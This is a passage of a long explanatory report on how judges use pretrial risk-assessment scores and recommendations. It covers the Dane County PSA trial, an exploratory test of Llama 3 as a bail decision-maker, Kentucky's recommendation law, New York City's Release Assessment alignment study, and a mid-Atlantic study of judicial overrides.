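Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky. That would widen an existing gap between the sexes, even though the PSA doesn't use sex. But the difference for women is about nine people, and chance could easily produce it. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences.

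Following the tool alone would have made more difference by race than showing judges the score did. The evidence that the tool produced more false positives than the judge was clearest for non-white and male defendants, and its total error rate was also significantly higher for non-white defendants. For white and female defendants, the comparison was inconclusive. The trial included only 400 women, so the result for them may just reflect a lack of data.

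### When to follow the tool

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a rule to decide when a court should show the judge the report and when the judge should follow it. They considered only rules based on the three PSA scores, and required that the answer change at most once as a score rose.

Under the best rules, judges would see or follow the report only when the violence flag was on and the other two scores were fairly high. Only about 300 of the 1,891 defendants had the flag, so a court using these rules would ignore the PSA in most hearings. Showing the report selectively lowered the error rate by an estimated 1 percentage point compared with never showing it. The estimated gain from selectively following the recommendation was 0.4 points under the most pessimistic assumption about unseen outcomes. Searching through many rules can turn up differences this small by chance, and the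 trial was too small to confirm them.

The rule for following the tool is also deliberately cautious. It keeps the judge's decision when the evidence is unclear and follows the tool only if the tool would do better even in the worst case.

### A test with Llama 3

Because the method needs only a recommendation for each recorded case, researchers can test other tools on the same data without running another trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024. They gave it the PSA's inputs, told it to act as a Dane County judge, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release and explain its choice.

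Llama 3 would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, overall and in every group by race and sex. Its false negatives generally didn't differ significantly from the judge's. The prompt may partly explain the false positives, because it told the model to impose cash bail if the risks were "too high" without saying how high that was or how often defendants in the county were rearrested. A different prompt could have made the same model more lenient. Llama 3 was also far behind the leading models by late 2026.

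### Why a recommendation changes decisions

The Dane printout contained both scores and a recommendation, so the trial cannot show which influenced the judge. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated their effects by studying about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky.

Before June 2011, Kentucky's pretrial officers could tell judges over the phone whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. A new law then recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The risk formula stayed the same. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk defendants, whose starting rate was 31%, than among high-risk defendants.

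Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate risk (13 points or fewer) and high risk (14 or more). Scoring just below the line raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 after it. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is an estimate of the recommendation's effect, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate among defendants just above the line.

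This is an upper limit, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously used in about 80% of cases. Allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in these marginal cases. The pattern was similar for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, although judges hardly needed a risk level to recognize them as low risk.

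If recommendations worked only by conveying information, they should have changed little for judges who already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation is that they reduce blame. A judge who releases someone on the state's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct / chance that money bail leads to detention > cost of detaining / cost of blame for misconduct

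Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge considers being blamed for misconduct four times as bad as detaining someone. The judge will set money bail if the chance of misconduct exceeds 0.5 × 1/4 = 12.5%. If a lenient recommendation makes the blame half as bad, the cut-off rises to 25%. A defendant with a 20% risk is now released without money bail, although the judge's forecast hasn't changed.

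McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), whose model Albright discusses, similarly treat a recommendation as a default that decision-makers are reluctant to depart from, whatever they believe about the case. The Kentucky data fit this idea but can't identify the source of the reluctance. Judges may have feared blame, deferred to the legislature or wanted to avoid giving a reason, which the law required for an override. Giving a reason took little effort, since it could be as short as "flight risk".

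Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that even miscalculated recommendations can affect sentences. When errors in calculating sentencing guidelines made the recommended sentence too high or too low, judges' sentences moved towards it.

### How judges describe using scores

Interviews suggest that judges weigh scores differently from case to case. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and watched hearings in one of them. Some judges relied on the score mainly when they had no time to read the file. One found very high or very low scores useful but saw little value in middling ones. Many set the score aside when the charge seemed more serious than the score implied. In one hearing, the judge interrupted a defence lawyer who was citing a low score and ordered detention because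 the defendant had allegedly used an extended magazine, which holds extra ammunition.

Judges also used scores to defend decisions they expected to be unpopular. One admitted citing the score to justify releasing someone whom a victim wanted locked up. When a score conflicted with the decision they wanted, judges would say they were ruling "despite" it. Esthappan notes that a judge who releases a high-risk defendant may face public anger if something goes wrong, but one who detains a low-risk defendant faces no such political risk.

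*The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) reports similar views among judges in three places that adopted the PSA early. Those who liked the tool most tended to say that it confirmed decisions they had already reached, and they recommended it for less experienced colleagues. They described overriding it in cases involving weapons, mental illness or domestic violence. One judge guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%, but the Dane trial found no sign of such a gain.

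A judge who says the score only confirmed a decision may have been influenced without noticing. In a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, cited by Esthappan, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, but 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. The two questions weren't identical, but at least some judges seem to follow recommendations more often than they agree with the scores, which hints at this kind of influence.

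### What agreement means once the judge has seen the score

Agreement between two forecasters is stronger evidence that they are right when they work separately, as COMPAS and the Broward volunteers did. The volunteers never saw the COMPAS scores. A judge's agreement with the tool is weaker evidence if the judge has read its recommendation, because some of the agreement may be copying.

Suppose a tool and a judge are each right 65% of the time and make independent errors, except that the judge copies the tool in some randomly chosen cases.

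| Judge copies the tool in | Raw agreement | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 54.5% | 78% |
| One-third of cases | 70% | 72% |
| Every case | 100% | 65% |

As judges copy the score more often, they agree with it more, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence of the tool's quality. If they agreed with it 100% of the time because they copied it, their decisions would add no evidence beyond the score itself.

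The Dane figures are far from that extreme. The judge agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases without the report and 75.5% with it, so most of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway. Even the 69.9% isn't fully independent, since the judge and the tool both drew on the criminal record. A county that showed the report in every hearing would see only the 75.5%. It could learn how much of that agreement the report caused by withholding the report in some cases, as Dane County did, or by having judges record a forecast before they open it.

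## Judges and the official release recommendation in New York City

New York City's judges, like those in Dane County, get an official release recommendation. Since November 2019 it has come from the Release Assessment, which replaced the checklist used when Kleinberg and colleagues studied the city. Before arraignment, the first hearing, the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer all receive a report with the score and the recommendation. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares the recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023.

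### From 25 points to a recommendation

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) describes the scoring. The agency, a non-profit under contract to the city, interviews people in the courthouse cells and checks their New York criminal records. Everyone starts with 25 points and can lose points for each of eight facts, so a high score means a low risk of missing court.

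| Recorded fact | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Latest bench warrant, usually for missing court | 6 if in the past year, 4 if one to two years ago, 3 if two to five |
| Two or more bench warrants in the past five years | 2 |
| Any conviction in the past year | 2 |
| Misdemeanor convictions in the past three years | 1 for one, 2 for two, 3 for three or more |
| Felony conviction in the past ten years | 1 |
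| Another case pending | 3 |
| Time at last two addresses | 5 for no address, 2 for under three years |
| No phone number | 3 |

A defendant whose only risk factor is having no address scores 20. Eighty-three percent of past defendants who scored 19 or 20 came to every court date, compared with 96% of those who scored 25 and 30% of those who scored 3 or lower.

The current charge does not lower the score, but it can affect the recommendation. A score of 19 or more always brings a recommendation of release on recognizance, and a score of 11 or less always brings a recommendation against it. Between 12 and 18, people charged with misdemeanors are recommended for release, while those charged with violent felonies get the middle recommendation, "consider all options". People charged with nonviolent felonies need at least 16 points to be recommended for release.

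The tool applies a stricter cut-off to people charged with violent felonies, even though their risk of missing court is no higher. In the agency's validation research, among released people whom the tool had recommended for release on recognizance, 92% of those charged with violent felonies attended every court date, compared with 86% for nonviolent felonies and 90% for misdemeanors. Peterson (2020), in *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*, explains that for each class of charge, the designers recommended release for as many people as they could without raising the projected number of missed court dates above earlier levels. Judges had presumably released fewer people charged with violent felonies, which left fewer missed dates to match, and if so, their past decisions helped set the tool's cut-offs.

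How lenient judges look compared with the tool depends heavily on its cut-offs. In the data used to build the new tool, the old one had recommended release on recognizance for 35% of people, and the new one would have recommended it for 88%. A court that released 60% throughout would have looked more lenient than the old tool but stricter than the new one.

The new tool ranks people fairly well. *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.796 for arraignments in 2022 and 2023, which is high for a pretrial tool.

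### Alignment and overall agreement

Goh and colleagues measure alignment separately for each recommendation. If the tool recommended release on recognizance, a decision aligns only if the judge ordered it. If the tool recommended against it, any other order aligns, whether supervised release (regular contact with programme staff), bail or remand to jail. They leave out cases where the tool recommended "consider all options", because no decision can depart from that recommendation.

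Overall agreement combines the first two groups. Both measures can be calculated from Peterson's figures for the tool's first four months, November 2019 to March 2020. The counts below are approximate because he gives the decisions as percentages.

| | Judge: release on recognizance | Judge: anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool: release on recognizance** | 17,033 | 4,470 | 21,503 |
| **Tool: not recommended** | 879 | 1,688 | 2,567 |
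| **Total** | 17,912 | 6,158 | 24,070 |

Judges followed the tool's recommendation in 78% of cases (kappa 0.28). Agreement was 79% when the tool recommended release on recognizance and 66% when it recommended against it. The overall figure mostly reflects the first group, which makes up 89% of the cases. Releasing every defendant on recognizance would therefore have produced 89% agreement, more than the judges reached. The overall figure also hides differences between charges. Agreement was 86% for misdemeanors (kappa 0.35) and 49% for violent felonies (kappa 0.11).

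In the later data, from 2021 to 2023, the tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of people.

| Charge | Tool recommended it | Judges ordered it | Recommendations followed | Most they could have followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% | 32% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% | 55% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% | 83% | 85% |

The last column is the second percentage divided by the first. If judges release 25 of 100 people on recognizance and the tool recommends it for 79, they can follow at most 25/79, or 32%, of its release recommendations, whichever people they choose. In all three rows the judges came close to that limit. The tool had recommended release on recognizance for nearly everyone who received it, so the low alignment in felony cases comes overwhelmingly from judges releasing fewer people than the tool recommends.

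### Where judges departed most

The charge made the largest difference. Among people with a perfect score of 25, judges ordered release on recognizance in 95% of misdemeanor cases, 71% of nonviolent felony cases and 39% of violent felony cases. None of these people had lost a point on the eight scored facts, so those facts cannot explain the gap. Kleinberg and colleagues had also found that judges weigh the current charge heavily.

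New York's 2020 bail reform ruled out bail in most misdemeanor and nonviolent felony cases, so judges who departed from a favourable recommendation in those cases usually ordered supervision. In violent felony cases with a favourable recommendation, judges ordered bail or remand for 41% of people and the milder option of supervised release for 29%. *Bail Reform at Five Years* (Rempel, Lu and Monaghan, 2026) reports that orders such as supervised release rose from 2% of the city's violent felony cases in 2019 to 34% in 2024. Release on recognizance fell by 11 percentage points, to 25%, over the same period, so supervision seems to have replaced some unconditional release as well as some bail.

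Firearm and weapons charges had the lowest alignment of the violent felonies, at 11%, compared with 48% for assault. An earlier study that Goh and colleagues cite found that people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to return to court. In May 2022 the state began requiring judges to consider a defendant's history with firearms in every case, but this can't be the main reason for the low alignment, which was already 14% in 2021.

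Judges also followed a favourable recommendation less often if the person had repeated warrants, a recent conviction or a pending case. They were about half as likely to follow it for people with no current address as for people who had spent three years or more at their last two addresses.

The borough mattered most for nonviolent felonies. Judges followed 39% to 43% of favourable recommendations in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island, 58% in Brooklyn and 72% in the Bronx. But Bronx judges followed only 67% of recommendations against release on recognizance in these cases, compared with 91% to 97% elsewhere. They were more lenient whatever the tool recommended, which a single agreement rate would have hidden. District attorneys' policies also differ by borough, and the study was not designed to separate their influence from the judges'.

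### The racial gap

The tool recommended release on recognizance for 78% of Black, 78% of Hispanic and 77% of white people charged with violent felonies. Judges followed that recommendation for 26% of the Black defendants, 32% of the Hispanic defendants and 43% of the white defendants. They ordered bail or remand for 44% of the Black defendants, 39% of the Hispanic defendants and 29% of the white defendants.

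The gap of 17 percentage points between Black and white defendants fell to 9 when Goh and colleagues controlled for borough, year, age, gender, charge, criminal record, housing and access to a phone. An invented example with one control, whether a person has lost any points, shows what such an adjustment does.

| Share released on recognizance | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
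| No points lost | 50% of 77 people | 41% of 50 people |
| Some points lost | 20% of 23 people | 11% of 50 people |
| Everyone | 43% of 100 people | 26% of 100 people |

Within each row of similar defendants, the gap in release rates is 9 percentage points. Controlling for points lost on the score removes the other 8, which arise because more of the Black defendants have lost points and judges release such people less often.

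The 17-point figure overstates discrimination if some of it comes from differences between cases that properly affect the decision. The 9-point figure may still be too high for the same reason, because the data contained only broad types of charge and nothing about what the prosecutor alleged or requested. It may also be too low, because the controls remove disparities that arise through criminal records. Those records depend partly on where police make arrests. Judges may also penalize a record more than its effect on court attendance justifies, which would fall hardest on the group with more records.

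Rempel and colleagues report that earlier research in the city and the state consistently found no racial difference in court attendance. The full gap is therefore hard to justify as a response to risk, although attendance is known only for people who were released. A better measure would compare Black and white defendants with the same chance of missing court, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull tried to do with older New York data.

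Goh and colleagues say their findings do not necessarily indicate overt racial bias. They attribute the narrowing of the gap to judges giving too much weight to factors such as criminal record and housing. But they also controlled for charge, borough, age and gender, so the 8-point narrowing can't be attributed to record and housing alone.

### Do judges overrate criminal record and housing?

Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give both too much weight. Their reasons are that the score already accounts for these facts and that 90% of released people with a favourable recommendation attended every court date.

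The first argument doesn't account for how much risk varies within the recommended group. A homeless man with 20 points and a settled one with 25 get the same recommendation, but by the agency's current figures, about 17 in 100 people like the first miss court, compared with 4 in 100 like the second. A judge who trusted the score completely but released only people with 23 points or more would never follow the recommendation to release someone with no address, who can score at most 20, or someone with a pending case, who can score at most 22. She would seem to overrate both facts, although she weighed them exactly as the tool does.

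Real judges behaved somewhat like this. In violent felony cases they followed 39% of favourable recommendations at 25 points, 29% at 23 or 24, and 17% from 19 to 22. A researcher could separate overrating from strictness by comparing people who reached the same score in different ways. A man with no address has 20 points, and so does a man with a pending case and less than three years at his last two addresses. If judges released men like the second far more often, they would be giving homelessness more weight than the tool does. The study's regressions include the separate facts but don't hold the score fixed, so they don't test this.

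The 90% attendance figure is better evidence that judges are too strict, but only in general. It covers only people whom judges released, and supervision may have helped some of them attend. Selective labels probably don't change the conclusion. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 100 people charged with violent felonies, judges detain 40 of them, and 92% of the other 60 attend every court date. Even if the 40 would have missed court at three times the rate of the 60, about 86 of the 100 would have attended if all had been released. The figure can't show whether judges detained the right 40 people.

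The law complicates the comparison further. New York's bail statute, published by the State Senate as *Securing order; when required; alternatives available; standard to be applied*, requires judges to decide whether someone poses "a risk of flight to avoid prosecution" and what would reasonably assure a return to court. Judges must also consider listed factors, including the charges, the criminal record, any history with firearms, violations of protection orders and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. Goh and colleagues acknowledge the tension, but argue that a listed factor should count only so far as it bears on returning to court. A judge who thinks the statute gives the charge or the record weight of its own disagrees with them about the law, but may have forecast attendance correctly. Giving weight to housing is harder to defend this way because the list doesn't name it,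 and it could count only under a general phrase about a person's "activities and history".

On the other hand, the tool probably overstates the risk of flight, which is the risk the statute describes, because it also counts people who miss a court date and soon come back. The Data Collaborative for Justice (2022), the research centre that later published the alignment study, reported that 15% of people in the city missed a court date in 2019, but only 8% missed one and were still absent after 30 days. Judges would therefore look even stricter if their decisions were compared with the risk of flight alone.

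Goh and colleagues also acknowledge that judges may never have looked at the recommendation. Saying that a judge overrates facts "already" in the score suggests that she counted them twice, which she could do only if she had read the score. A judge who ignored the report may still have given those facts too much weight, but she did not deliberately override the recommendation. The headline of Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* refers to judges "ignoring" the tool, but the study doesn't show whether they did.

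The study makes a strong case that judges were stricter than court attendance required, and the comparison at 25 points shows that the charge was a large part of the reason. The claim about record and housing may be right, but these data don't establish it.

### Similar departures elsewhere

*Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* (Copp, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in a large county in the southeastern United States. After the county adopted a risk tool, time in detention hardly fell and release without financial conditions hardly rose. Copp and colleagues attribute this largely to judges, who often replaced the tool's recommendation with a more punitive decision, frequently one involving money. They did this particularly for Black and Latino defendants.

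They also linked the use of discretion to higher rates of pretrial failure, which the New York study did not examine. If the judges had departed because they knew of real dangers, and their stricter conditions had worked, failure rates need not have been higher. But the link does not show that the departures caused the failures. The financial conditions may have made people's lives less stable, but judges may also have departed in cases that were riskier to begin with.

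Comparing judges gives firmer evidence. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that judges who usually followed a tool's release recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, with no difference in recidivism. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. Judges who departed from the recommendations often did so because they penalized criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool did. This supports the suspicion about criminal history in New York, though the study covered different courts and measured new offences instead of missed court dates.

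A tool's influence can also fade. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that introducing a tool in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but for no more than two months. In New York, judges followed 44% of favourable recommendations in violent felony cases before the pandemic reached the courts in March 2020, 33% by the end of that year and 30% in 2023. The pandemic and the bail reform arrived within months of the tool, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from judges losing interest in the recommendations.

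The courts do not appear to have responded publicly to the New York study. Goh and colleagues thank staff at the state's Office of Court Administration for comments on a draft but do not describe those comments. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) quotes only two of the study's authors, one of whom, Michael Rempel, wants judges to have more training and a chance to ask questions about the tool. The study's publisher is not neutral on detention, and it contributed to a report on judges by a coalition that the Campaign to Close Rikers convened. A reply from the judges could at least establish whether they read the recommendation before ruling.

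## Judges who override a bail algorithm in a mid-Atlantic city

New York's judges may never have looked at the algorithm's recommendation. Bail judges in one large mid-Atlantic city almost certainly did, because they usually decide before the hearing, using the report that contains it. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 of these judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020 to find out whether judges who override the algorithm make better or worse decisions than it would have made alone.

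### What the report adds to the score

The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, prior arrests and convictions, pending charges, and being on probation or parole. It then gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest and release for everyone else, with phone or in-person check-ins at the higher scores. It never recommends money bail.

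The report also gives the judge information that the score leaves out, including a detailed description of the charges and the defendant's address, telephone number, race and gender. A pretrial officer can add notes about aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness, and can recommend a different decision if a supervisor agrees. Officers recommended a different decision in about 8% of cases, nearly always detention.

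In a sample report, the defendant scores 4 for risk of a new arrest and 5 for risk of missing court, and the algorithm recommends release with in-person check-ins. But the defendant is homeless and was charged with endangering the welfare of children while on release for similar charges. The officer recommends overriding the algorithm.

The hearings take place by video and generally last less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attend, and judges rarely ask the defendant anything. The report therefore contains most of what the judge knew, and the researchers could code the private information in it. Most studies of judges have no record of such information.

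### Overall agreement

The table counts anyone who left jail before trial as released, including people who paid bail. People who could not pay count as detained.

| | Judge: released | Judge: detained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm: release** | 28,208 | 3,784 | 31,992 |
| **Algorithm: detain** | 3,142 | 2,721 | 5,863 |
| **Total** | 31,350 | 6,505 | 37,855 |

Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. Raw agreement was therefore 82%, but the two sides' overall rates would have produced 73% by chance. Kappa is

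(0.817 − 0.727) / (1 − 0.727) = 0.33

A judge who released everyone would have agreed with the algorithm 85% of the time, more often than the real judges did.

In New York City, most disagreements arose because judges were stricter than the tool. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges detained 17% of defendants and the algorithm would have detained 15%. That difference in strictness accounts for only 642 of the 6,926 disagreements, and the rest are about which defendants to detain.

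The judges did respond to the recommendation. The share of defendants released drops by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

### Who gets each kind of override

The first two columns of figures cover people whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and the last two cover people whom it recommended releasing.

| | Lenient override | Detained as recommended | Harsh override | Released as recommended |
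|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests (average) | 17.9 | 19.9 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| On probation or parole | 46% | 65% | 52% | 18% |
| Drug charge | 47% | 40% | 27% | 24% |
| Traffic charge | 28% | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Homeless | 7% | 13% | 13% | 3% |
| No telephone | 9% | 14% | 17% | 7% |
| Out-of-state address | 1% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Aggravating factor noted | 0% | 0% | 14% | 12% |
| Officer recommended an override | 5% | 1% | 31% | 6% |

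People who received lenient overrides had slightly shorter records than the others recommended for detention, and more often faced drug or traffic charges. People who received harsh overrides had longer records than the others recommended for release, and were more likely to have no home, no telephone or an out-of-state address. Their files were only slightly more likely to include an aggravating note, but officers had recommended an override about five times as often. Even so, judges detained only about 40% of the people for whom the algorithm recommended release and the officer urged detention.

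Money bail makes these groups harder to interpret. Of the people released through lenient overrides, 82% had paid bail, and only 2% had left without any conditions. A judge who set bail in one of these cases may have expected the defendant to stay in jail. Some harsh overrides may have happened because the judge set bail that seemed affordable but the defendant couldn't raise it. Homeless people are presumably less able to pay, so their larger share of harsh overrides may partly reflect poverty rather than the judge's view of their risk.

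### Comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate

Among people released, 29% of those who got lenient overrides missed court or were arrested again, compared with 14% of those released as recommended. A judge may knowingly accept more risk than the algorithm's designers did, so the higher rate doesn't show that the lenient overrides were mistakes.

Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they estimate what the misconduct rate (the share who miss court or are arrested again) would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest new-arrest scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does will match its misconduct rate, however strict she is. She chose better than the algorithm if her rate is lower and worse if it is higher.

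Judges detained some of those low-scoring people, so their behaviour on release is unknown. The researchers estimated it as follows:

1. Take all defendants at or below a certain score.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of these defendants released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Fit a straight line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
4. Repeat this for other scores, to cover the range of judges' release rates.

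As in New York, judges working similar shifts see similar defendants, so extending the line to the point where everyone is released should show how the whole group would have behaved. The main New York comparison did not require extending a line beyond the data.

For example, suppose judges who release 80% of the people with new-arrest totals of 18 points or fewer see a misconduct rate of 14.6%, and judges who release 90% see 14.2%. Extending the line to full release gives 13.8%, the study's actual estimate for this group. The group makes up 84.5% of all defendants, so the algorithm's misconduct rate is 13.8% when it releases 845 of every 1,000 people. The next table compares this with an invented judge who also releases 845 people, and with a lottery.

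| Who chooses the 845 people | Misconduct rate | People with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 13.8% | 117 |
| Lottery | 14.7% | 124 |
| Invented judge | 16.0% | 135 |

The judge's choices lead to 18 more people with misconduct than the algorithm's, and 11 more than drawing names at random.

This method assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law in this city requires. It also assumes that the line continues in the same way beyond the data and that a judge who is lenient on one shift is lenient on others. Without the comparison between judges, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

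### Most judges do worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it and 10% do better. Nearly 70% of judges do worse than they would by choosing at random. On average, overrides raise the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year.

The 90% figure changes little when the researchers alter the method. It is between 87% and 90% if they extend the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assume the best or worst about the remaining defendants. It is 89% for new arrests alone, 76% for missed court dates alone and 91% when each offence is weighted by its estimated cost to society. A machine-learned model using the same facts as the algorithm would have outperformed 95% of the judges.

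The lottery result is much less reliable. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, and the estimate falls from 69% to 41% without the adjustment for shift and time. It also implies, oddly, that the people judges detained would have committed misconduct less often than the people they released. For every 1,000 defendants, judges released 828, of whom about 132 (16%) committed misconduct. The lottery's rate of 14.7% means that 147 of the 1,000 would have done so if everyone had been released, which leaves only 15 of the 172 detained people (9%).

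The detained people had about twice as many prior arrests on average, so it is hard to believe that they were so much safer than those released. If the two groups had been equally risky, the average judge would have matched the lottery. The researchers call it surprising that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate.

The estimate that 10% of judges do better than the algorithm is also uncertain. Its standard error is 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. The evidence that judges differ in skill is stronger, because the differences persist over time in a way that luck alone would not produce. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge predicted from the first half to be 1 point worse than the algorithm was on average 0.69 points worse in the second.

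Experience, party, gender and having a law degree did not significantly predict a judge's performance. Judges who had been police officers did worse, and the researchers speculate that this may be because police work rewards fast decisions. Police background was one of several characteristics they tested, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Similar overrides, different results

To look for reasons, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. They put 43 judges in the low-skill group because each was at least 90% likely to be doing worse than the algorithm. The other 19 make up the high-skill group, a generous label because only about a third that many judges are estimated to beat the algorithm.

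The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and released similar shares of defendants at every risk score. Given the same score, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole and about 2.5 points more likely to release someone facing a drug charge. None of the 12 recorded facts that the researchers compared had a significantly different effect on the two groups' decisions. (When they looked only at people recommended for release, low-skill judges penalized pending charges more.)

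This makes it very hard to sort good overrides from bad ones using recorded facts. Suppose two judges each see 100 people on probation with the same score, and each detains 20. If released, 10 of the first judge's 20 would have been arrested again, but only two of the second judge's. A decision tree would describe both judges' overrides as 20% of people on probation with that score, although the first judge chose far better. The Broward groups had the same problem, because defendants whose outcomes only COMPAS predicted correctly looked much like those whose outcomes only the volunteers predicted correctly.

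### Evidence on private information

If high-skill and low-skill judges treat the recorded facts alike, their results must differ for some other reason. Angelova and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts available to the algorithm. They then estimated how each judge would have done by following their group's model at the same release rate.

| Difference in misconduct rate, in percentage points | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
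|---|---|---|
| Imitating model compared with the algorithm | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Judges compared with their imitating model | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| Judges compared with the algorithm | −1.5 | +3.5 |

Models of the high-skill and low-skill judges' decisions performed almost equally well. The high-skill judges did better than their model, which suggests that they had good reasons for departing from their usual pattern. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, as the New York judges did against a model of their own decisions.

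The difference is probably exaggerated, because the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to measure them. Some judges will have landed in the high-skill group partly through luck, and the −1.7 includes that luck.

The report's extra facts give some idea of what the private information was. With the score and recorded facts held fixed, an out-of-state address lowered the chance of release by 9.1 percentage points with low-skill judges and 3.3 points with high-skill judges. The researchers say that an out-of-state address is a weak predictor of misconduct. Low-skill judges gave less weight than high-skill judges to a violent charge against an adult and to aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct.

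But these differences explain little of the gap in performance. When the researchers added the extra facts to the imitating models, the high-skill judges still did 1.7 points better than their model and the low-skill judges 2.5 points worse. So even a coded version of the report leaves out most of what separates the groups. The difference could come from details in the charge description or from a combination of facts that the models missed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence on private information suggestive and note that the sample has only 62 judges.

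The conditions that judges set offer another possible explanation. Among defendants with the same score, high-skill judges were 9.9 points less likely to set money bail, 9.3 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. Angelova and colleagues see this as a better use of private information about what defendants need. But if the treatment and supervision worked, some of these judges may have had low misconduct rates because they made the people they released safer. The study's measure of skill can't distinguish this effect from better forecasting of who was safe.

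The researchers also asked judges how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to impose financial conditions, and 28 answered. Eight of the 11 high-skill judges gave above-median weight to a defendant's financial resources, compared with six of the 17 low-skill judges. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, also reports that lower-performing judges appeared to give more importance to race, but that result comes from two judges. Most judges rated race at 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, so even an above-median answer could mean race mattered very little.

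### Reactions to alarming cases and elections

Private information can also mislead a judge. Sometimes a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Such a case provides very little information about the next defendants, and usually a different judge had released the person. Angelova and colleagues examined what judges did after their first such case.

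Over the next four shifts, judges' release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower than before, and it was back to normal by the fourth. The rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Most of the extra detentions were harsh overrides, in which judges detained people whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

Release rates fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and hardly changed among high-skill judges. In a graph in the NBER summary, the low-skill judges' release rate is lowest two shifts after the case, at about 12 points below normal. These results fit the idea that low-skill judges react to irrelevant information, but the difference between the groups narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064).

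If judges had learned something useful from the alarming case, the people they released afterward should have been less likely to commit misconduct. Their misconduct rate fell by only 0.1 points, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real improvement. The judges also quickly returned to their usual behavior, which looks more like a passing reaction than learning.

Elections can have a similar temporary effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Judges may therefore agree with the algorithm more often without trusting its forecasts more, because following a recommendation to detain may be safer for a judge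 seeking votes.

### If judges followed the recommendations more often

The RAND study by Anwar and colleagues found that judges in the same system differed widely in how often they followed the tool's recommendations to release. Fifteen percent of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The area a judge represented and the judge's age and previous occupation helped predict how often the judge followed the recommendations. About half the variation was not explained by anything the researchers knew about the judges.

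The judges who followed the tool most released far more defendants than those who followed it least, but the defendants assigned to them had no higher rate of recidivism. This rate covers all the defendants assigned to a judge, including those the judge detained, so it avoids the main difficulty in the mid-Atlantic study, which had to estimate how detained people would have behaved. If the stricter judges had been detaining mainly dangerous people, their defendants should have reoffended less.

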